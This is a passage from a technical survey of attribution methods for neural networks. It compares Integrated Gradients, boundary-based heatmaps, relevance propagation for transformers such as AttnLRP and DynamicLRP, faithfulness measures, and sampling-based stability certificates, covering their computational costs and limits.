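All three boundary-based methods do better than Integrated Gradients on insertion and worse on deletion. Their deletion scores may be worse because they describe a different change to the image. The deletion test usually turns pixels black, which is the change that Integrated Gradients describes when its baseline is black. A boundary-based heatmap describes a change that is usually too small to see, and the pixels that matter for it need not be the ones that lower the class score most when turned black.

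In their 2024 comparison on five networks, Zhu and colleagues again found that MFABA had worse deletion scores than Integrated Gradients on every network. MFABA lost its overall advantage on the two vision transformers. On MaxViT-T, its insertion score was 0.420 against 0.530 for Integrated Gradients, and its deletion score was 0.307 against 0.172. On the other transformer, its insertion score was slightly higher than that of Integrated Gradients, but its deletion score was more than twice as high.

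They treat insertion as the main measure because networks are vulnerable to adversarial changes, which could make deletion scores misleading. But this vulnerability doesn't explain poor deletion scores for boundary-based methods. These methods look for adversarially sensitive pixels, so we would expect them to score well if removing a few such pixels were enough to lower the output.

AttEXplore, which several of the same researchers developed after MFABA, computes more gradients to produce better heatmaps. At each step of the attack, it averages the gradients of several randomly altered copies of the image, so the number of gradients grows with the number of copies. In the 2024 comparison on Inception-v3, it raised the insertion score from MFABA's 0.396 to 0.461 and lowered the deletion score from 0.040 to 0.029.

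### An attack that computes its attribution once

Attacks can also use attributions, and one does so with few gradients. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, consider an attacker who can't see inside the target network and so builds an adversarial image for another network, hoping it will fool the target too. Since different networks tend to rely on similar features, it helps to disrupt an internal layer instead of just the final output. To do this, the attacker has to know which units in the layer matter.

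Zhang and colleagues extend Integrated Gradients to internal units, which they call neurons. Let yⱼ be the output of neuron j and F the class score. As the input moves from a black image to the photograph, the neuron's attribution is

Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ)·(dyⱼ/dα) dα

The first factor is how strongly the class score responds to the neuron, and the second is how fast the neuron's output changes along the path. The attributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the total change in F. One backward pass gives the first factor for every neuron in the layer. The paper counts a separate gradient for each neuron for the second factor, or nearly a million gradients per step.

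To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues assume that the two factors have zero covariance along the path. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages. The average of the second factor is simply the neuron's total change, yⱼ − y′ⱼ, where y′ⱼ is its output for the black image. This leaves

Aⱼ ≈ (yⱼ − y′ⱼ) · (average of ∂F/∂yⱼ along the path)

and only one gradient per step.

The assumption can be badly wrong for a single neuron. Suppose a path has two steps. In the first, the class score responds to the neuron with slope 1 and the neuron changes at rate 2. In the second, the network has saturated and both the slope and the rate are 0. The exact attribution is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1. The approximation multiplies the average slope, ½, by the average rate, 1, and gives ½. If the neuron changed at the same rate but only in the second step, its exact attribution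 would be 0 and the approximation would still be ½. The slope and the rate vary along the same path, and saturation can easily make them rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the earlier layers determine one factor and the later layers the other, but this does not stop the two from being correlated.

Even without the assumption, the million gradients were avoidable. The derivative dyⱼ/dα is the rate at which the neuron's output changes with α, so one can estimate it from the outputs at neighbouring steps, which the forward passes already provide.

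The approximation lets the attack compute the average slopes once for the original image and reuse them as fixed weights. Each later step computes one gradient to lower the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. With 30 steps on the path and 10 in the attack, for example, this takes 40 gradients, while recomputing the weights at every attack step would take 310.

The attack's adversarial images, built on Inception-v3, fooled a related network, Inception-v4, in 85.0 percent of cases. An older attack that weights neurons by activation times gradient reached 83.2 percent, and one that targets only the final output reached 41.1 percent. Against one network trained to resist such attacks, the three rates were 31.5, 20.0 and 8.1 percent, respectively.

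These results show that the approximate attributions help choose which neurons to disrupt, but not that the individual scores are accurate. An attacker can tolerate errors because they can check the target's output to see whether the attack worked. A user who saw a score of ½ instead of 1 in an explanation could not detect the error.

Attacks that recompute an attribution at every step need more gradients. Zhu and colleagues tested one called Momentum Integrated Gradients, which uses an Integrated Gradients attribution as the direction of each step. With 20 steps on each attribution's path and 10 in the attack, this would take 200 gradients. When they built heatmaps along this attack's path, the insertion score on Inception-v3 rose to 0.534, the highest in their comparison.

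### Attacks on the heatmap itself

Some attacks try to change only the heatmap. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work showing that invisible changes to an image can alter a heatmap drastically while the prediction stays the same. Finding such a change can take far more computation than changing the label.

To choose a direction, the attacker has to differentiate the attribution to find how each pixel affects the heatmap. If the heatmap comes from Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, ten steps of the attack involve 500 gradients and further backward passes through each of them. ReLU networks are harder to attack this way because their gradient is constant within each region where the same units are active, so a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the gradient. The attacker has to smooth the network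 first or try random changes.

Checking for success also takes longer. A single forward pass can confirm that the prediction is unchanged, but the attacker must also compute a new heatmap and decide how different it has to be from the old one.

The same problem makes it slow to test whether heatmaps are stable. Myana and colleagues randomly altered each of 100 images 50 times. With 200 steps per heatmap, this takes a million forward and a million backward passes for each method.

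### Why step counts mislead

A million passes can take half an hour or most of a working day, depending on the method. Myana and colleagues timed five path methods for a ResNet-101 on an A100 graphics card. The last column multiplies the time per step by the 200 steps they used in their experiments.

| Method | Milliseconds per step | Seconds for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.59 | 0.32 |
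| Important Direction Gradient Integration | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients | 1.98 | 0.40 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 9.37 | 1.87 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 31.68 | 6.34 |

The second and third methods use the same straight line as Integrated Gradients but distribute each change in output among the pixels according to their squared gradients. This adds little time. Blur Integrated Gradients moves from a blurred image to the sharp one, and blurring the image anew at each step takes most of its time. (Researchers abbreviate both this method and the boundary-based one as "BIG", so their timings are easy to confuse.)

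Guided Integrated Gradients is 20 times slower per step than Integrated Gradients for another reason. It uses the gradient at each point to choose which pixels to change next, favoring those with small gradients. Each point therefore depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the graphics card can't compute several steps at once. Methods that follow an attack have the same limitation for a single image, but they can still process many images at once.

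Despite taking extra time, Guided Integrated Gradients scored worse than ordinary Integrated Gradients on deletion for all six networks that Myana and colleagues tested on ImageNet, and worse on insertion for four of them.

On short social media posts, Aghababaei and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds per text for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps and 0.046 seconds for DeepLIFT, which needs roughly one forward and one backward pass. The 300 gradients took only ten times as long as DeepLIFT, presumably because the graphics card computed them in batches. Sequential Integrated Gradients, a variant, gives each word its own path while the other words stay fixed, so the number of gradients grows with the length of the text. It took 4.66 seconds per text and scored better only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to ten words or word pieces.

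The amount of work per step can also vary widely. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) constructs a path along which the predicted probabilities gradually become equal for all classes. Each step requires two gradients and the approximate solution of a large system of equations. Solving the system takes M products, each about as much work as a gradient, so T steps take roughly T·(M + 2) gradients. With 50 steps and M = 10, that is 600 gradients, twice as many as Integrated Gradients needs with 300 steps.

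On an H100 graphics card, processing one image at a time, FRInGe took from 44 seconds per image for VGG-19 to 319 seconds for ResNet-152. This was 4.7 to 22.3 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps, depending on the network. Despite the extra computation, the sum of FRInGe's scores for ResNet-50 differed by 42 percent on average from the change in the network's output between the two ends of the path FRInGe actually followed.

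The speed of the comparison method, Integrated Gradients, also depends on how it is run. Martino and Tschiatschek's version took 11.6 seconds for ResNet-101, or about 39 milliseconds per step. Myana and colleagues needed 1.6 milliseconds per step for the same type of network on an older card, which suggests that Martino and Tschiatschek ran the steps one at a time or in small groups. At the faster rate, 300 steps would take about half a second, and FRInGe's 228 seconds per image would be about 480 times as long instead of 20. However, FRInGe might also run faster with many images at once.

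## Relevance propagation in large language models

Attribution takes more computation for language models because they write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and an attribution explains one of these logits. A 200-token answer therefore has 200 outputs to explain, each of which depends on the prompt and the answer so far.

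Inputs can also be very long. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected errors from models working as agents, where the input averaged 12,374 tokens. Removing one token at a time takes one forward pass per token, and each pass takes longer on a long input because the attention layers compare every token with all the earlier ones.

Memory is the other limit on relevance propagation, because the backward pass needs results from each layer that a forward pass alone could discard once the next layer has used them. In attention layers, these results include a weight for every pair of tokens. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, at two bytes per weight, needs about 2 GB for the weights alone at 1,000 tokens and 34 GB at 4,096 tokens. Efficient attention routines avoid storing these weights, but *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues,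 2024) could not use such routines in its cost measurements because several of the methods it compared need the weights.

### A prompt of 1,000 tokens

The table compares the methods for one output token.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Activations in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 1,001 | 0 | One layer at a time |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | All layers |
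| Integrated Gradients, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | All layers |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 1, modified | All layers |
| Relevance propagation with checkpointing | 2 | 1, modified | Grows with the square root of the number of layers |

The memory for Integrated Gradients assumes that the steps run one after another. Running ten at once saves time but takes ten times the memory. Checkpointing keeps the results of only some layers and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. (Achtibat and colleagues call its memory growth logarithmic in their text, but the square root in their table is right for a single extra forward pass.)

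Relevance propagation saves less computation compared with removing tokens one at a time when every token of a long answer needs its own heatmap. One forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the logits for all the answer's tokens, so token removal can produce all 200 heatmaps for a 200-token answer in about 1,200 forward passes. Relevance propagation needs one forward and 200 backward passes, which reduces its advantage from a factor of 500 to a factor of 6. If one heatmap for the whole answer is enough, a single backward pass can start from all 200 logits and return the sum of their heatmaps.

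For the largest models, memory can matter more than the number of passes through the model. Achtibat and colleagues tried to explain a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on four graphics cards with 40 GB of memory each. Removing tokens worked on inputs up to the full 4,096 tokens, but relevance propagation ran out of memory on the longer ones, even with checkpointing. At two bytes per parameter, the model itself takes up 140 of the 160 GB.

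### Rules for attention

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score x for that pair. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values:

sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ),  O = Σᵢ sᵢVᵢ

The epsilon rule divides relevance among the terms of a weighted sum whose weights are fixed after training. Attention weights depend on the input, so arguably they should receive some relevance too. In 2022 Ali and colleagues proposed treating attention weights as constants, a version that Achtibat and colleagues call CP-LRP. All the relevance then goes to the values. The resulting heatmap shows what information the layer passed on, but the queries and keys that determined where it came from receive no relevance.

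AttnLRP adds a rule for products. Each term sᵢVᵢ receives its share of the output's relevance, then passes half of that share to the weight sᵢ and half to the value Vᵢ. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split by starting both factors at zero and switching them on one at a time. In either order, the product stays at zero until both are on, so neither factor deserves more credit. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor in turn, with the other held fixed, would give both the full share and double the total relevance.

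For the softmax, AttnLRP uses

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where R′ᵢ is the relevance of weight i and Rᵢ that of its score. This is gradient × input for the softmax alone.

Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.1 and 0, which give weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and the values are the numbers 4 and −4. The output is 3 − 1 = 2, and we start with a relevance of 2. The two terms receive 3 and −1. Half of each goes to the weight and half to the value, so the weights receive 1.5 and −0.5, as do the values. The relevance of the weights adds up to 1, so the first score receives 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1) = 0.825. The second receives 0 because the score itself is 0. The product rule then divides the 0.825 equally between the query and the key.

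The softmax rule loses 0.175 of the relevance in this example. Achtibat and colleagues accept the loss because a softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its scores are zero, much as a unit with a bias gives an output without any input. Forcing conservation can be worse, because a score of zero may then receive relevance that the layer below has to divide by a number close to zero. On one example with Llama 2, two earlier rules that enforced conservation produced relevances with magnitudes up to 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

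Normalisation layers need a different treatment. They divide a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient × input therefore gives scores that almost cancel, and the bias term absorbs nearly all the relevance. Like the earlier method of Ali and colleagues, AttnLRP instead passes the relevance through unchanged, which amounts to treating the divisor as a constant.

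These rules do not cover every part of a transformer. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier methods overlook positional encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, and that this omission violates conservation of relevance.

### One backward pass with a modified gradient

All of these rules fit into an ordinary backward pass. As with the epsilon rule, each unit's relevance is its output times a coefficient c, so a product z = a·b has relevance z·c. An ordinary backward pass gives a the coefficient b·c, which would make its relevance a·b·c, the full relevance of z. Halving the coefficient gives a the ½·z·c that the product rule requires.

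| Operation | Change to the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with trained weights | None |
| Activation function | Replace the slope with output divided by input |
| Softmax | None |
| Product of two computed quantities | Halve |
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant |

Multiplying the final coefficients by the input gives the attribution. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proved that this gives the same result as the explicit rules and showed how to program it. For example, to halve a gradient, one can write the product a·b as ½·a·b plus another ½·a·b that the software treats as a constant. The output does not change, but only the first term contributes to the gradient.

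Their version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on a BERT model, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same modified gradient to forecasting networks and averages the size of each input's relevance over many examples.

### How faithful AttnLRP is

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing the vectors of input tokens with zeros, once from the highest-scoring token down and once from the lowest-scoring token up. They measured the area between the two logit curves, where a larger area indicates greater faithfulness. The table gives results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using 4,000 texts for each task.

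| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient × input did little better than random scores, although it differs from AttnLRP only in the changes listed in the previous table. The attention layers accounted for only about half of AttnLRP's gain over CP-LRP. The rest came from the feed-forward layers, which in Llama also multiply two computed quantities.

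AttnLRP's new attention rules made little difference in image transformers. On one network, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP scored 6.06 when both used the gamma rule. AttnLRP scored only 2.79 when it used the epsilon rule throughout.

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on about 29,000 sentences, using them to explain why a model preferred a singular or plural verb. They assumed that the relevance should fall on the verb's subject. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, the subject was among AttnLRP's two highest-scoring tokens in 88 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent for the version that treats attention weights as constant. On the small GPT-2 model, AttnLRP scored 71 percent and the constant-weight version 74 percent. A third method, ALTI-Logit, which follows contributions forward through the layers, reached 87 percent on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why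 the results differ between model families with such similar components. AttnLRP's lead on Llama is therefore weak evidence that it would do better on a different kind of model.

### DynamicLRP: rules for single operations

The original AttnLRP software needs adapted code for each architecture. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias published in December 2025, instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It applies these rules by following the graph of operations that is already recorded for computing gradients.

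Some rules need values that this graph doesn't contain, such as the two terms of a sum. DynamicLRP puts a placeholder, called a promise, in their place and continues down the graph until it finds an operation with a stored value. It then recomputes the missing terms from that value and passes the deferred relevance down the path it has already searched. The missing values are usually close by. In an image transformer with 779 operations, DynamicLRP made 224 promises, and the search paths were about one step long on average.

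The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model without attention. This shows that relevance can pass through nearly every operation, but not that the resulting attributions are faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on only four of the models.

On the image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for faithfulness. DynamicLRP was faster, processing 9.7 images per second compared with 6.0, but used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB because it keeps the whole graph. On VGG16, it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an older relevance propagation library, but was slower and used more memory.

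For text, the researchers used models that answer a question by marking the start and end of a passage. The token with the highest relevance score lay inside the model's chosen passage in 97.5 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6 percent for Flan-T5-large. This is a fairly easy test, because such a model scores each position using that position's final vector, and skip connections carry the token's original vector directly into it.

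The method's inventors recommend it for models of 100 million to a billion parameters, far smaller than the models for which memory is the main problem. Their example rule for addition also divides relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute size, so a term that lowered the output can receive positive relevance, as with f = 3x₁ − x₂ earlier. Transformers add each layer's output to its input, so this rule could affect the signs of many relevance scores.

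### Layer-wise Target Propagation

A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector and a fixed vector t for that token. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) send t backwards through the network, with attention weights and other activations frozen, to get an adjusted vector for every position in every layer. A component's score is the dot product of its output and the adjusted vector at that point. After one forward and one backward pass, scoring each attention head or neuron takes only one small multiplication.

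Where paths branch, the method assigns each one a weight. By default, the value path gets 0.5, the query and key paths get 0.25 each, and the two factors in a feed-forward layer get 0.5 each. AttnLRP's rule of splitting relevance equally between the two factors of every product gives the same weights. The method also uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and treats the normalisation divisor as constant. With the default weights and no biases, its scores for input tokens should therefore equal AttnLRP's. Jantsch and colleagues leave AttnLRP out of their main comparison, so their results don't show an improvement over it.

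The table gives results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Each result is the probability that remained for the correct token when only the highest-scoring tokens were kept, minus the probability that remained when those tokens were removed.

| Method | Short facts | Questions about a text | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
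| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Its lead is largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. When a single passage contains the answer, the plain average of the attention weights does almost as well.

Layer-wise Target Propagation is faster than activation patching, which overwrites one component at a time and reruns the model, but the time saved depends on the length of the text. Patching took 5,371 seconds on the questions, compared with 129 for Layer-wise Target Propagation, and 15 seconds on the short facts, compared with 5. On the questions, Layer-wise Target Propagation had a higher peak memory use, at 17.5 GB compared with 15.6 GB for patching.

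Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores for 1,024 attention heads with the results of patching on 200 sentences. Fourteen heads ranked in the top 20 by both methods. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but 0.39 over all heads, because the order of the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect is mostly noise.

When they removed and restored heads and neurons on the same task, ranking attention heads by how strongly they activate scored higher overall than their method, at 92.9 compared with 86.9. On the short facts, their method scored 123.5 because the selected components alone gave the correct token a higher probability than the full model did. This counts as success under the measure, but a subset that leaves out the components that lower the correct token's probability doesn't reproduce what the model did.

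The scores also add up to far less than the logit. Jantsch and colleagues report that the softmax rule absorbs about 2.3 percent in each layer, which they call a small proportion. If they measured the 32-layer Llama model and the percentage refers to the original logit, the total is 74 percent, which would match the average error of 0.73 they found at the input. The ranking of tokens can still be good, but a token's score does not represent its share of the logit.

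The method also explains logits rather than probabilities. A component can raise a token's probability by lowering the logits of other tokens, and an attribution of that token's logit alone does not include this effect.

### Relevance propagation on real errors

Tan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by explaining the logit of the wrong token a model wrote minus the logit of a better alternative. Input tokens that favoured the error then get positive scores, and those that favoured the alternative get negative scores.

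The researchers collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks for instruction following, acting as an agent, mathematics and programming. For each failure, four language models proposed the first token where the answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers kept a case only if replacing that token led to a correct answer and the wrong token's logit exceeded the replacement's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. About 196 cases remained, roughly a fifth of the total. This selection largely leaves out failures that build up over several steps without a single decisive token.

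In most of the remaining cases on three of the benchmarks, the researchers could see a cause in the AttnLRP heatmap. Most often, an important word had too little relevance. In one example, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, but the smallest model wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score in that model's heatmap, whereas in a larger model's it clearly counted against the comma.

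Mathematics was the exception, with many errors unexplained. One model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with 0 instead of 1. The correct value is about 1.415, and every digit needed to compute it was in the prompt. The model probably miscalculated, which a heatmap of the input can't show. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons in such cases, but leave this to future work.

Two of the researchers judged by eye whether a heatmap explained an error, so these results partly measure plausibility. Masking gives better evidence of faithfulness. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token.

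They also found that larger models and later stages of training gave more negative scores on the same cases, which they take as evidence of real improvement. Some of this change is arithmetic. A model that prefers the right token has a negative logit difference, so scores that roughly reflect this difference must become more negative in total. The location of the change is more informative, because the instructions counted against the wrong token only in the larger models.

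### Why tracing every connection takes more passes

One backward pass gives a relevance score for every token's hidden state (its vector of activations) in every layer, but it does not show how much relevance each state passed to each state in the layer below. Suppose two tokens' states each have a relevance of 1 in two adjacent layers. Each state in the upper layer may have passed all its relevance to the same token's state below or to the other token's state, and the scores would be the same.

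Finding the connections requires a separate backward pass from each state to the layer below. With 1,000 tokens and 28 layers, that means 28,000 passes. Each covers only one layer, so together they take about as much computation as 1,000 complete backward passes. The average agent task has 12,374 tokens, which raises the total to the equivalent of more than 12,000 complete passes.

Tan and colleagues reduce this by ignoring states with a relevance below 0.01 and by processing many starting states at once. Batching makes better use of the graphics card but does not lower the number of starting states. They also add up the relevance of all the neurons in a state, which makes the graph small enough to read but hides detail that may be needed to understand errors in arithmetic.

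The graphs explained some errors that the heatmaps did not. In one case, after repeating a request, a model should have opened its answer with a double angle bracket but wrote "First". The instruction to use brackets had a strong negative score, so it had influenced the model. The graph showed the instruction's influence overtaking that of "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in layers 18, 20 and 23.

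### Measures that reward keeping more words

Faithfulness tests on text usually delete the highest-scoring words or keep only those, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. Because this can leave broken sentences, Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions in 2024. Their sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and replaces the vectors of the other tokens with zeros. The result is

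max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

where D is the distance between the model's output probabilities for the altered and the intact text, and D₀ is that distance when all the vectors are zero.

A method can get a perfect result by giving every token a score of 1, because the test then keeps the whole text and D is 0. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that this affects real comparisons. The table gives their results for film reviews on a Llama 3.1 model. Value Zeroing removes one token's value vector at a time, and Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention.

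| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores came second among the eight methods they compared, apparently because they kept the most words.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed share π:

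(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. For example, one method might give four tokens scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and another 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The original test keeps 1.11 tokens on average for the first method and 1.7 for the second. Setting π = 0.425 raises the first method's scores to the power ½, which makes them identical to the second's, so the two methods get the same result. The final measure is the area under the curve as π runs from 0.05 to 0.95.

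After the correction, random scores came last on the same film reviews, at 0.551, and the other methods ranged from 0.559 to 0.603. The differences are small, and Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. They leave open whether this is because the model needs the context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

The corrected comprehensiveness measure is also hard to interpret, because one dataset can change which method has the best average. On Llama, Grad-ELLM has the best average over five datasets, at 0.919. But values reach 2.4 on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, while none exceeds 0.82 on the other four. Without that dataset, Value Zeroing has the best average, at 0.568, and Grad-ELLM has 0.550. The comparison did not include relevance propagation.

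For longer answers, Huang and Chan repeat the test at every fifth generated token and average the results. One measure takes 285 forward passes per tested token, with 15 random selections for each of 19 values of π. Relevance propagation produces the heatmap in two passes.

The test can also run with the attention weights either recomputed for the altered text or fixed at their original values. Fixing them measures the effect of the words' content alone, which is close to what CP-LRP describes. Recomputing them includes changes in which words the model attends to, so this choice could affect a comparison of CP-LRP with AttnLRP.

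### Random words and human rationales

The random-removal test in *ICE*, published in March 2026, controls for the number of words more directly, because it compares selections of equal size. *ICE* also found no correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human rationales, the words that people had marked as the reasons for an answer. Some of the most impressive results for relevance propagation measure plausibility to people, so they are not good evidence of faithfulness. When Mixtral, a model with 8 expert networks per layer, answered questions about a text, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer in 96 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues rightly report this as a measure of plausibility, since the model may also have used words outside the answer. Their token-removal test on Llama 2 is better evidence of faithfulness,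 although, like other removal tests, it gives the model unnatural inputs.

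## A statistical certificate for the stability of an explanation

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph that a vision transformer classifies as a loggerhead sea turtle. When the researchers kept only the patches that LIME had selected and set all others to zero, the label stayed the same. When they restored three of the other patches, the label changed to "coral reef". Someone who saw only the selected patches would probably expect the label to stay the same as more of the photograph was restored. Jin and colleagues measure how often this happens and give a certificate for the result, which is a proved bound with a stated probability of error.

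### Hard and soft stability

The explanation here is a set of features rather than a list of scores. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and select the 49 with the highest attributions. They then consider additions, which keep all the selected patches and restore up to r of the other 147, where r is the radius.

An explanation is hard stable at radius r if no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. Soft stability asks how many additions change it. Its measure is the stability rate, the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged:

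τᵣ = Pr[f(x ⊙ α′) and f(x ⊙ α) give the same class]

Here α marks the selected features, ⊙ sets all unmarked features to zero, and α′ is an addition of up to r features, chosen uniformly at random. Hard stability is the case τᵣ = 1.

Suppose only four patches are unselected, and one of them, showing coral, changes the prediction whenever it is present. At radius 1, four of the five additions (counting the empty one) preserve the prediction, so the stability rate is 0.8. At radius 2, seven of the eleven additions preserve it, so the rate is 0.64. The explanation is not hard stable at either radius. If instead the prediction changes only when two particular patches are both present, the explanation is hard stable at radius 1 and has a stability rate of 10/11, or 0.91, at radius 2.

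Explanations that look alike can have very different stability rates. On the blog DebugML, the same researchers show two selections of patches for one image, one from LIME and one from SHAP, which estimates each patch's average effect over the orders in which patches can be switched on. The selections largely overlap, but at radius 2 the LIME selection has a stability rate of 0.37 and the SHAP selection 0.76.

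The definition compares the prediction after each addition with the prediction for the selected patches alone, which may differ from the prediction for the whole image. Suppose the network predicts "sea turtle" for the whole image but "coral reef" for the selected patches. If it still predicts "coral reef" after each addition, the selection gets a perfect rate as an explanation of "sea turtle". Checking the prediction for the intact image rules this out and takes one more forward pass.

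The stability rate at a large radius can also depend mostly on additions smaller than that radius. At radius 3, 98 percent of the possible additions restore exactly three patches. At radius 100, a random addition restores about 74 patches on average and almost never more than 90, because there are far more ways to choose about half of 147 patches than to choose 100 of them. The stability rate at radius 100 is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of restoring 100 patches. Jin and colleagues mention that one can avoid this by computing a separate rate for each exact number of added patches and reporting the lowest.

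### The sampling bound

Checking hard stability directly would take 529,544 forward passes at radius 3 and about 10¹⁵ at radius 10. The Stability Certification Algorithm estimates the stability rate from a sample:

1. Run the model on the selected features alone and record the predicted class.
2. Draw N random additions of up to r features.
3. Run the model on each and compute the share τ̂ that gives the recorded class.

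By Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for the points on Ra-NEM's insertion curve, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most δ if

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, this is log(20)/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 forward passes are enough, plus one for the selected features alone. For ε = δ = 0.05, it takes 738. The number does not depend on the size of the image, the radius or the network, and the method needs no gradients. Integrated Gradients with 75 steps also takes about 150 passes.

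In one example on DebugML, the estimate is 0.953, which matches 143 successes out of 150. The true rate is then at least 0.853, with 90 percent confidence.

That confidence applies to one explanation at one radius. If a hospital certified 1,000 heatmaps this way, the bound would allow about 100 of the estimates to be off by more than 0.1, though the real number would probably be smaller because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. To certify one image at ten radii with 90 percent confidence that all ten bounds hold, one can set δ to 0.01 for each radius, which raises the sample size per radius from 150 to 265.

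### When every sample preserves the prediction

If all N sampled additions give the original class, a smaller sample is enough for a one-sided statement. Suppose that more than a share ε of all additions changes the prediction. The chance that N random draws all miss them is then at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, and this is below δ when

N ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − ε)

| ε and δ | Samples for the general bound | Samples if all preserve the prediction |
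|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 26,492 | 459 |

Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but the bound only limits how often a random addition changes the prediction, whereas hard stability requires that none does. If exactly one of the 529,544 additions at radius 3 changed the answer to "coral reef", 22 random samples would miss it 99.996 percent of the time. Finding it with 90 percent probability would take about 1.2 million random draws, more than twice the number of checks needed to test every addition once.

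This matters if someone might choose the additions deliberately, since they need only one combination that changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical certificates may be insufficient where the stakes are high. The bound is still informative for ordinary use. They drew 150 samples in their experiments, and if all 150 preserve the prediction, we can be 90 percent confident that at most 1.5 percent of additions change it.

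### Results on images and text

Jin and colleagues ran a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet images, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 short social media posts. For text, each token counted as one feature. They compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, MFABA and a random selection, always keeping the top quarter of the features.

On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the two gradient-based methods, and all four beat the random selection. On text, the methods were hard to tell apart. As with RISE and the deletion test, part of LIME and SHAP's lead may come from their resemblance to the measure, since they find important patches by switching patches on and off, and the stability rate is measured the same way.

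A low rate can also be due more to the model than to the explanation. The transformer in the opening example gave the right answer for the whole photograph and for the selected patches alone, but a wrong one for the selected patches plus some of the others. A network that behaves this way on partly blank images will make many selections unstable, including faithful ones. Comparing the rate with that of a random selection on the same image helps separate the two causes. Jin and colleagues note that the results also depend on the share of features selected and on how the rest are masked, so a certificate obtained by setting patches to zero does not carry over to blurred patches.

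### Smoothing certificates

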